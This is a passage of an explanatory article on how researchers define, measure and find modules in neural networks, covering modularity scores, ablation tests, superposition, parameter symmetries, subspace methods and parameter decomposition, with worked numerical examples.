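# Building neural networks from modules with separate computational roles

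## What counts as a module in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer sets by training on examples. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots are all neural networks. Training produces a function that works, but usually the same parts of it contribute to many different computations, and nobody can identify the part that does a given job. Researchers have therefore been trying to find modules inside trained networks, or to train networks that divide into modules, each with its own computational role. They have not fully agreed on what should count as a module.

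The basic units of a network are its neurons. Each neuron holds a single number, its activation, and the neurons sit in layers. Every connection from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. To get a neuron's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. For a whole layer this comes to

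h_new = max(0, W·h_old + b),

where h stands for the list of activations, b for the biases, and W for the weight matrix, the table of all the weights between the two layers.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure rewards tidy organisation, so if a weight that already serves one task can also reduce the loss on another, gradient descent will adjust it for both.

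### Why researchers want modules

A module is a part of a network that researchers can study, remove or replace with little effect on the functions of the other parts. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026), a review of work in AI and neuroscience, explains that a modular design lets an engineer split a problem into sub-problems, replace a module with an improved version, remove one that the system no longer needs, or use one in a different system. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, describe the hope that people could understand a network by inspecting each module separately and then combining what they learn into an account of the whole.

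Modules would also make edits predictable. A developer who wants to remove a language model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry would like to delete one part without affecting the model's ordinary chemistry or its French. In an entangled network, the same deletion may change behaviour that nobody thought to test.

Some definitions are stricter. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) take four conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of the mind. A module should carry out only a sub-function of a larger function, respond only to certain types of input, and have restricted access to information outside itself, and damage to it should leave the other modules working. The last condition is closest to the definition above, and a part could meet it while failing the others, for example by responding to every kind of input.

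### Wiring, function and use

Designers build some modules into a network. In Salatiello's formal definition, a network is modular if its output has the form f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x)), where each m is a module with its own parameters and φ combines their outputs. Usually a routing function also chooses which modules run on a given input, as in a mixture of experts, where a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small subnetworks. Other modules form during training, when a group of neurons in an ordinary network comes to handle one task without anyone having designed it to. Researchers then have to find the module's boundary themselves, and two methods may give different boundaries.

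Even when the boundaries between modules are fixed in advance, training determines what each module computes. One module may end up performing the work of two, or a single task may be spread across all of them. It therefore helps to distinguish three properties that "modularity" can refer to.

Structural modularity means strong connections within groups of neurons and weak connections between groups. It depends only on the weights, and not on the data or the activations, as in the definition that Filan and colleagues use. Functional modularity means that different parts are causally responsible for different functions. Establishing it requires an intervention, such as switching a part off. Usage-based modularity means that different inputs activate different parts of the network. It is the easiest of the three to observe because it only requires recording activations, but a part's activity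 is weak evidence that the part is responsible for a function. Béna and Goodman illustrate this with a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson. A speedometer tracks a car's speed very well, but someone who studied only the speedometer would learn little about what moves the car.

Béna and Goodman also built a network that has a lot of structural modularity but little functional modularity. It consists of two modules of 25 neurons each, densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the two have the same parity (both odd or both even). Ideally, each module would recognise its own digit and pass the other module a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied what fraction of the possible connections between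 the modules existed, and measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate network to read each digit from one module's activations, ablated one module to see which digit performance fell on, and compared a module's activations across inputs that shared one digit and differed in the other.

All three measures gave similar results. Even with fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between them, the modules specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only when they were almost disconnected. With 25 neurons in each module, one in nine is about 70 connections in each direction, which is a lot of capacity for a task that needs only one bit of communication. The task was very well suited to specialisation, so these results suggest that separate wiring alone is poor evidence of separate roles, although large networks may behave differently from these toy ones.

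### Measuring the wiring

The usual score for structural modularity comes from the study of networks in general, including friendships and web pages. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, starts from the obvious idea of dividing the nodes of a graph so that as few links as possible run between groups. This fails at once, because putting every node in one group leaves no links between groups at all. What matters, he argues, is whether fewer links run between groups than chance would produce. The score Q is therefore the share of links that fall within groups minus the share one would expect if the links fell at random and each node kept its number of links:

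Q = (1/2m) · Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m), summed over all pairs i, j in the same group.

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if a link joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of links at node i, and m is the total number of links. For example, two triangles joined by one extra link have seven links, six of which lie inside a triangle. Each triangle has half of all the link-ends, so we would expect half of the links to fall inside a triangle by chance. Q is then 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. With two groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Béna and Goodman's network scores 0.4 when one in nine of its cross-connections is present, a score they describe as very modular.

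Q's weakness here is that a neural network must first be turned into a graph of this kind, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that. Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node and use the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link, which leaves out the biases. For networks that process images with convolutional filters, they treat whole channels (sets of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image) as the nodes and add up the absolute values in each slice of a filter. Taking the absolute values of weights also discards their signs. If two neurons always have equal activations and connect to a third with weights of +5 and −5, their effects cancel, but the graph still has two strong links.

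Another doubt is whether the chance baseline in Q suits a neural network. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) say this is not obvious, since the baseline grew out of the theory of random graphs, where a link is typically either present or absent. They built their own graph from similarities between neurons instead of from the weights.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler score that works on weights directly. They assign the input neurons and output neurons of a layer to k clusters and define clusterability C as the share of the layer's total squared weight that lies within clusters:

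C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same cluster) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs).

Suppose a layer has four input neurons and four output neurons, so W is a 4 by 4 matrix. If each of two clusters holds two inputs and two outputs, eight of the sixteen weights lie inside a cluster and eight connect different clusters. If the inside weights are all 2 and the others all 1, the inside weights contribute 8 × 2² = 32 and the others 8 × 1² = 8, so C = 32/40 = 0.8. If all sixteen weights are equal, C = 8/16 = 0.5. Squaring makes large weights count for more than small ones and prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling. It also gives a smooth formula that gradient descent can optimise, so researchers can add C to the training objective to reward a network for separating its clusters.

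A value of C is hard to interpret without the number of clusters. With k clusters of equal size, the random level is 1/k, so 0.6 is barely above chance for two clusters and far above it for eight. C also has the limits of any measure based only on weights. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights and the bias going into a neuron and halving all the weights coming out of it leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. This rescaling still changes C if neurons differ in how much of their weight stays inside the cluster.

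### Testing function by switching parts off

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a network does. They switch the part off, or replace its activations with something uninformative, and see what the network can no longer do. Golechha and colleagues use two ablation tests. In the on test, they set the activations of every cluster except one to zero. If the network still does the task, the remaining cluster is sufficient for it. In the off test, they set only one cluster's activations to zero. If performance collapses, that cluster was necessary.

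The two tests can give different results. If a cluster is sufficient but not necessary, another part of the network can substitute for it. A cluster that is necessary but not sufficient probably performs one step of a longer computation. In a small image classifier that Golechha and colleagues trained to keep its clusters separate, one cluster passed both tests for recognising trucks. But groups in an ordinary network, trained without that pressure, also specialised in particular labels, so the separated wiring may not explain the result.

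Removing parts of a network one at a time can understate their importance when they are redundant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a small classifier in which removing either of two neurons did limited damage, because the remaining neuron still represented the features that the other had supplied. Removing both did more damage than the two separate removals added together.

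Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, apply the same logic to individual weights. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty that pushes the mask to delete any weight the chosen task does not need. To check whether the remaining weights serve only task A, they train the mask on A and test the masked network on both A and B. They also invert the mask, so that it deletes exactly those weights. If only A needed them, the network should now fail at A and still do B.

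Even if switching off one part of a network ruins long division and spares addition, that part may not serve long division alone. Long division may simply be more fragile and fail first whichever part is removed. Double dissociation addresses this problem by requiring that removing part A impairs only function A and that removing part B impairs only function B. A difference in difficulty could explain one of these results but is unlikely to explain both. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call double dissociation the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience and apply it to small recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activations back in at each time step).

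Looking for a double dissociation is a strong test, but not a conclusive one. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience work which found that single-lesion experiments can mislead about causes, even when they look for double dissociations. In their own networks, when the two modules could exchange a lot of information, specialisation dropped as soon as the exchange began. A module that looks specialised at one step of the computation may therefore not look specialised at the next.

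### Circuits and superposition

A circuit is the smallest set of connected parts that researchers have found sufficient for a given behaviour. One way to find it is to remove connections repeatedly, keeping only those whose loss would impair the behaviour. A circuit therefore resembles a cluster that passes the "on" test, but it need not be a module. The search tests only one behaviour, so two circuits may share neurons, and deleting one may well break the other.

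Neurons are shared partly because of superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. A network with two neurons can represent three features by giving each one a direction in the plane of possible activations, 120 degrees from the other two. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so anything that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

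A network can still be functionally modular when its modules share neurons. Suppose a network computes two independent quantities, a and b, and one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b. Switching off either neuron damages both quantities. But the sum of the two activations depends only on a, and their difference only on b, so removing the sum while keeping the difference deletes a and leaves b intact. The two quantities lie along separate directions that do not line up with single neurons. A set of such directions spans a subspace.

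Saha and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. They scored the result with an index of double dissociation that accounts for both selective and collateral damage. In networks with the softplus nonlinear function, ablating groups of neurons gave an index of 0.59. In networks with tanh, about 30 per cent of the neurons looked specialised for one task based on their activity, but ablating neurons gave an index of 0.00 because the collateral damage outweighed any selective effect. When the researchers searched for subspaces instead and tested them on held-out data, the index in the tanh networks rose to 0.37 for subspaces at right angles to each other and to 0.47 without that restriction.

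## Why single neurons and weights are poor units

Anyone looking for modules has to decide what the modules consist of. Neurons and weights are the obvious choice because they are the parts a network's designers define, but there are two objections to using them. One is that they are poor units for understanding a network, because a single neuron or weight may not correspond to any one function. The other is that they are poor units for optimisation, because the value of changing one weight depends on how the others change. The first objection is true of only some networks, while the second is true of nearly all of them but implies less than one might expect.

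### Different weights, same function

Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so they have the same loss on any data. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) defines a parameter-space symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. Any quantity that changes under such a symmetry is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the network has learned.

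The simplest symmetry is permutation. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of d neurons has d! equivalent orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. The seventh neuron in one trained network therefore need not correspond to the seventh neuron in another.

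ReLU neurons also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). With c = 100, for example, an incoming weight of 3 becomes 300 and an outgoing weight of 2 becomes 0.02. The size of a single weight is therefore a bad guide to its importance. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which favours some values of c over others, but this preference is unrelated to the task.

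*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two more ways to change a network without changing its function. One can insert a neuron with any incoming weights, as long as its outgoing weights are zero. This neuron may respond strongly to cats without affecting the network's output. One can also duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Ablating one copy then removes only half of the original neuron's effect.

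Permutation and scaling reorder or rescale whole neurons without mixing one neuron with another. If ten neurons form a module, the same ten still form a module after a permutation. These symmetries are a reason not to treat a neuron's position or a weight's size as meaningful, but a neuron could still be a good unit.

Rotation is a more serious problem, because it does mix neurons. A rotation replaces each activation in a layer with a weighted combination of all of them, while preserving lengths and angles. Suppose that two layers follow each other with no nonlinear function in between, so that the output is W₂W₁x. Every rotation matrix Q has the property that QᵀQ = I, where I is the matrix that changes nothing, so

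W₂W₁x = (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x.

A network with the weights QW₁ and W₂Qᵀ computes the same function as the original, but each activation between the two layers is now a mixture of the old ones. A ReLU between the layers would break this equivalence, because it acts on each neuron separately, and mixing two ReLU outputs generally gives a different result from applying the ReLU to the mixture.

Language models contain a large linear stage of this kind. Most of them are transformers, in which a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, passes through the whole network. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes a block as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear function. Suppose a rotation Q changes x to Qx, and the weights W_in and W_out are replaced with W_inQᵀ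 and QW_out. The nonlinear function still receives the same input, because W_inQᵀQx = W_in x. The block then adds QF(x) to Qx, which gives the old sum rotated by Q, and the next block's weights can be changed in the same way. Transformers also normalise the stream between blocks. A common method, RMSNorm, only divides the stream by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the numbers, which singles out one direction.

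*QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with four-bit numbers, uses this symmetry to remove unusually large activations by rotating the model. The rotation alone does not change the model's output, but it changes the value of nearly every coordinate of the residual stream. A researcher who had worked out what coordinate 212 meant would have to start again. The loss gives no reason to favour any coordinate, though training may still favour some, for instance because Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately.

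### Removing a neuron or removing a direction

A small example shows what can go wrong when a researcher ablates neurons in a rotated network. Take again a network that computes two independent quantities, a and b, and stores them in two neurons as a sum and a difference:

n₁ = (a + b)/√2, n₂ = (a − b)/√2.

Dividing by √2 gives the pair (n₁, n₂) the same length as the pair (a, b), so one is a rotation of the other combined with a reflection. A later linear layer can recover both quantities exactly, as a = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b = (n₁ − n₂)/√2. If a = 3 and b = 1, the two activations are about 2.83 and 1.41.

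Setting n₁ to zero makes the later layer compute (a − b)/2 instead of a, which gives 1 rather than 3, and (b − a)/2 instead of b, which gives −1 rather than 1. Setting n₂ to zero instead gives 2 for both, so both are wrong again.

Removing only a requires removing the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, along which the activations vary with a. This means replacing the activations n with n − (n·v)v. Since n·v = a, the two neurons now hold b/√2 and −b/√2, or about 0.71 and −0.71. The later layer reads 0 for a and 1 for b, so b is unchanged even though both neurons changed. A researcher who only ablated neurons would wrongly conclude that this network cannot compute a without b.

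Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in real networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images generated to excite this neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that these share. They call such neurons polysemantic. Weights have the same problem, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They therefore propose directions in a layer's activations as the basic units of a network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note that attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) and whole layers do not always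 match single computations either, and they split the weights into parameter components instead.

However, *Zoom In* also contains some of the best evidence for single neurons as units. After studying neurons for thousands of hours, Olah and colleagues came to believe that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable. Their main example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. When they rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also traced in the weights how the network builds these detectors from simpler ones, and they set weights by hand that largely reproduced the detectors' behaviour. This is much better evidence than a correlation between a neuron and a picture, although they could not rule out that rare inputs excite the same neurons for another reason.

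### Why some networks specialise by neuron

Whether neurons are good units may depend on something as small as the choice of activation function. Neuroscientists have studied this in small recurrent networks that learn many short laboratory tasks at once, such as remembering the direction of a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two. In one set of 256 networks with different designs, over 80 per cent of those with softplus or ReLU formed more than five clusters of neurons, each active in its own group of tasks. About 80 per cent of those with tanh or a rectified version of it formed only two clusters, the fewest that the clustering method allowed.

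In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks and suggested a reason. A network performs best if computations that could interfere with each other occupy directions at right angles. Two activation patterns are at right angles if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding the products gives zero. Softplus and ReLU never produce negative activations, so no product can be negative, and the sum is zero only if no neuron is active in both patterns. Together with a penalty on total activity, this favours giving each computation its own neurons. Tanh can produce negative activations, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though they use the same two neurons. As this account predicts, Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in tanh networks, but the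 clusters did not line up with neurons.

This may not be the whole explanation. Rectified tanh is never negative either, but most of the networks in the group that included it formed few clusters. Like ordinary tanh, it levels off for large inputs.

The modules in these networks seem to be steps of computation that many tasks share, because the clusters did not correspond to whole tasks. When Driscoll and colleagues set the output of one cluster to zero, this impaired performance only on tasks that required a delayed response. Silencing another cluster, which was active when the correct response was opposite to the stimulus, hardly changed the network's activity on tasks that required a response towards the stimulus. Several tasks that required remembering a direction shared the same ring of stable states, with each position on the ring storing one direction. Such sharing persisted in two-task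 networks that were nearly ten times larger and free of noise, so a shortage of neurons is probably not the cause.

### Looking for modules in subspaces

Saha and colleagues built a test for modules that do not line up with neurons. They take the activations h of a layer and learn a matrix Q that turns them into a new list, z = Qh. The first block of z is for function A, the second for function B, and the rest holds everything else. They allow Q three degrees of freedom:

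- As a permutation, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- As an orthogonal matrix, Q may rotate the activations, so each block is a set of directions at right angles to those of the other blocks.
- As a general linear map, Q may be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. The directions no longer have to be at right angles.

In the recurrent networks, they trained Q together with two simple readouts, so that each block alone contained enough information for its task. Then they ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, converted z back into ordinary activations, and let the network continue. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. For example, if the intended drops are 0.6 and 0.5 and the unintended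 ones are 0.1 and 0.05, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The main comparison used networks of 256 neurons that had learned all 11 tasks to over 95 per cent accuracy. It used the same two unrelated tasks as before, responding opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli.

| How the two tasks were separated | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron, based on activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
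| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned permutation, which searches for a better choice of neurons, reached only 0.08 for tanh, so a poor choice of neurons does not explain the zero. In the softplus network, about 74 per cent of the neurons were specialised for one of the tasks, and the simple method recovered most of the separation that a rotation found.

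A general linear map can do anything that a rotation can, so it is no surprise that it scores higher in the tanh network. Saha and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that a flexible enough map could separate any two functions, whether or not the network does: the method often fails. They tried to separate picking the stronger stimulus from the same task with a delay added, and from a version in which a cue determines which stimuli count. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear map scored no more than about 0.05 in either type of network. If tasks share a step of computation, as Driscoll and colleagues found, there is no way to delete that step for one task only.

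The second reply comes from a different experiment, in which ten tanh networks received noisy motion and noisy colour and had to report one or the other. Linear maps separated the two functions, with an index of about 0.28, but neurons and rotations did not. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 per cent, about chance, but accuracy on colour only from 87 to 84 per cent. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01, so the separation must reflect something in the networks. It is incomplete, because removing the leftover block reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72 per cent, which shows that they also depend on something they share.

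The same experiment shows that looking only at what activations represent can be misleading. Using ordinary regression, Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the motion signal and another that predicted the colour signal, each accounting for about three quarters of the variance. Removing these directions changed accuracy by less than half a per cent, so the networks did not rely on that copy of the information.

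This matters for their results on larger models, which rely on retrieval rather than ablation. They trained Q on pairs of pictures that showed either the same scene in two painting styles or two scenes in the same style. They looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in the "content" subspace and in the "style" subspace. In Swin Base, an image transformer, same-style neighbours were 1.1 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace when Q was a permutation, 7.2 times when it was a rotation, and 16.1 times when it was a general linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the other image models gave similar results, but ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, showed hardly any separation.

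An experiment on language models separated grammar from meaning, using sentences with the same structure but different words, and sentences that paraphrase each other. The score measures how much better each subspace was than the other at finding its own kind of match, where 0 is no advantage and 1 is a complete one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, permutations scored 0.00 for both grammar and meaning. Rotations scored 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning, and general linear maps scored 0.95 and 0.79.

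These large differences make it very likely that the information lies in separate subspaces that are not visible in single neurons. It is still unknown whether the models also use the subspaces separately. Saha and colleagues say it would help to remove the content subspace and check whether the model fails to recognise objects but can still judge textures. Another limitation is that GPT-2 XL is a 2019 model and very small by current standards.

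The claim that neurons are poor units for understanding is therefore strongest for the residual stream of a transformer, where single coordinates have no special status because rotating the activations, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. It is weakest for networks whose activations cannot be negative, some of which do specialise by neuron. For other networks, one has to test each case, and a failure to find modules among the neurons does not show that the network has none.

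### The value of changing one weight

The objection about optimisation may sound odd, because gradient descent adjusts individual weights and plainly works. The difficulty appears when several weights change at once. If θ stands for all the weights and δ for a change to them, the loss after the change is approximately

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient, which contains the slope of the loss for each weight. H is the Hessian, a table with an entry for every pair of weights. Its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much a change in weight j alters the slope for weight i. The term gᵀδ adds up a contribution from each weight. The off-diagonal entries of H add Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ for each pair, which can't be attributed to either weight alone.

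Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both inputs are 1, and the correct output is 1. With squared error, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². If both weights start at 0, the loss is 1, both slopes are −2, and every entry of the Hessian H is 2. Raising either weight alone to 1 changes the loss to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, but raising both gives 1 − 4 + 4 = 1, which is no better than the start. The effect of raising w₁ on the loss therefore depends on what happens to w₂.

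The interaction would disappear if x₁ and x₂ were never active on the same example, because H₁₂ is twice the average of x₁x₂ over the examples. One could then choose each weight without regard to the other. Likewise, if every entry of H that links group A of weights to group B were zero, one could make small changes to A and B independently, which is close to what people want from a module. But ordinary training doesn't push these entries towards zero, and a network with a million weights has about 500 billion pairs to check. The formula is also only accurate near the current weights. Deleting a module is a large change, so an ablation might still show that two groups depend on each other even if the entries linking them are zero.

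Gradient descent can still reduce the loss. Making a step ten times smaller shrinks the first term by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of a hundred, so the interactions hardly matter if the step is small enough. Gradient descent then recalculates the slopes before the next step.

Training can damage a module that works well, because the loss measures only the performance of the whole network. For example, a task might require two modules to be right at once, with module A right 90 per cent of the time and module B 10 per cent, independently of each other. The network then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. An update that reduces A to 60 per cent and raises B to 30 per cent doubles the success rate to 18 per cent, so training would favour it even though it makes a mostly accurate module much worse. Scoring each module separately would avoid this, but someone would have to know in advance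 what each module should do.

### Searching over whole modules

Some researchers have tried to make the module the unit of search. *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) gives each layer of a network a pool of small modules and uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose a path, meaning a few modules in each layer. The algorithm picks two paths at random, trains each for a while with gradient descent, and replaces the worse one with a slightly altered copy of the better one. Once the network has learned a first task, the algorithm freezes the modules on the winning path, resets the others and searches for a path for a second task, which may reuse the frozen modules. On some pairs of small image tasks and video games, the network learned the second task faster than it would have from scratch.

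In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) use a controller to choose modules separately for each input. Their training procedure samples several choices for an example, keeps the one that gives the best prediction, and uses gradient descent to improve the chosen modules and make the controller more likely to choose them again. They wanted to avoid module collapse, in which a few modules receive all the inputs, and therefore all the training, while the rest stay useless. Their language experiments used the Penn Treebank, which contains about a million words.

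Both lines of work stayed small, probably because of the number of combinations. If three of a layer's ten modules are active, there are 120 choices for that layer. Three such layers allow about 1.7 million paths, and ten allow about 6 × 10²⁰. PathNet has to train a path before it can score it, and the method of Kirsch and colleagues has to run several choices for every example. Modules also interact, just as weights do. Each score applies to a whole path, so a good module on a bad path gets a low score. Gradient descent also keeps changing what the modules compute, which makes earlier scores unreliable. Both methods require the designer to define the modules in advance, so they cannot find the modules inside a network trained in the ordinary way.

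## Finding better units in the parameters of a trained network

Parameter decomposition takes a network trained in the ordinary way and writes its full list of weights as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components, rather than sorting the weights into groups. It tries to choose the components so that each captures one mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve neurons in many layers, but a single vector of weights could still contain it. Removing that vector should change the output only on inputs for which the network uses the fact. Such a vector would come close to being a module, even though it has no neurons of its own.

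### Splitting a weight matrix into pieces

Recent versions of the method work on each weight matrix separately and write it as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

A rank-one piece uvᵀ reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. For activations x, its output is (uvᵀ)x = u(v·x), which is u scaled by how far x extends along v. If x is at right angles to v, the output is zero. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Pieces from different matrices that work together can later form a full parameter component.

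For example, let W be the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and let v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, the same kind of rotated directions as in the previous section. Then

W = 4v₁v₁ᵀ + 2v₂v₂ᵀ.

The first piece is a matrix with 2 in all four places. The second has 1 on the diagonal and −1 in the other two places. Both pieces therefore contribute to every weight. But on the input (3, 3), the first piece gives (12, 12) and the second gives (0, 0), so deleting all or half of the second piece doesn't change the output. On the input (3, −3), the first piece gives (0, 0) and the second gives (6, −6). Deleting a single weight changes the output on both inputs. For example, setting the top-right weight to zero gives (9, 12) and (9, −6) instead of (12, 12) and (6, −6).

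Other sums also give W. For example, each column could be a piece, so that the first piece uses only the first input and the second piece only the second. Both (3, 3) and (3, −3) would then need both pieces. The split along v₁ and v₂ is better if the network only receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), because each input then needs only one piece, but the columns are better if it only receives inputs with a single non-zero entry. The right decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

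### Four demands on the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues want a decomposition to meet four demands:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Any set of pieces that contains the needed ones is enough to produce the original output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The fourth demand rules out treating the whole network as one piece. The third is the strictest. Suppose piece A adds 5 to an output and piece B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded pieces at once would not detect that either matters. Under the third demand, both count as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output by 5.

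Without this demand, a decomposition could pass the test and still be worthless. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate component for each training example, which produces the right output on that example and is switched off on all others. One more component makes them all add up to the network's original parameters. This decomposition is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails once the test also switches on components that an example supposedly doesn't need, because they interfere with the output.

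The third demand would also let researchers study a network one behaviour at a time and combine the results. If one set of pieces is enough for input x₁ and another is enough for x₂, the two sets together must work on both inputs.

In the current version of the method, a computer learns the pieces by repeating four steps:

1. The original network runs on some text, and the computer records its activations and its output.
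2. A second network reads these activations and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece at each token.
3. The computer multiplies each piece by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the piece stays fully on. If g = 0, it may be on, off or anywhere in between, depending on r.
4. The original network runs again with the masked pieces in place of its weights. Gradient descent adjusts the pieces and the second network to bring the output closer to the original and to make the importances smaller.

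Step 4 penalises high importances because otherwise the second network could set every g to 1 and nothing would be ablated. An extra matrix holds the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. Its importance is always zero, so the output also has to stay nearly the same when this matrix is removed.

### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each of its components spans the whole network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, then trains the components with the highest estimates to reproduce the original output on their own. A penalty also favours components that use few directions and few layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more nonlinear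 functions than it has neurons.

Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identified three faults in this approach. Each component takes up as much memory as the original network. The researcher has to decide in advance how many components an input should use, and the method only works for a narrow range of choices. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

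Their stochastic method replaces the large components with rank-one pieces. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 3,840. Learned importances replace the gradient estimates, and no one has to choose the number of active pieces. The method also draws the value r in each mask at random, so over many training steps it tests many combinations of full and partial ablations. It solved the earlier toy problems and two harder ones on which the first method had struggled. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended it to small transformers.

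Random ablation has its own weakness because it mostly tests average cases. Suppose ten unneeded pieces each add 0.1 to an output and ten others each subtract 0.1. Under random masks, most of these effects cancel, and the output typically moves by only about 0.13. But deleting the ten pieces that subtract and keeping the ten that add shifts it by 1. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of ablations in decompositions trained with random masks and found some that did much more damage than random ablation.

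Adversarial parameter decomposition, described in a paper dated April 2026, runs this search during training. While gradient descent improves the pieces, an opposing procedure adjusts the masks to make the output as wrong as possible. It can ablate pieces only to the extent that the second network has marked them as unneeded. The new version also corrects a fault in how the older one measured simplicity. With the older measure, some rank-one pieces seemed to perform two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activations pointed along v or against it. The new version adds a penalty that is larger for one piece needed for half of the tokens than for two pieces each needed for a quarter of them.

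Requiring the output to survive every possible ablation would be a mistake. In a network with superposition, unused circuits always cause some interference, and an opponent with enough freedom can combine these small effects to change the output, as in the example with twenty pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the opponent use the same masks for all the texts in a batch, so that it can't exploit accidents of a single text. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

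### Decomposing a small language model

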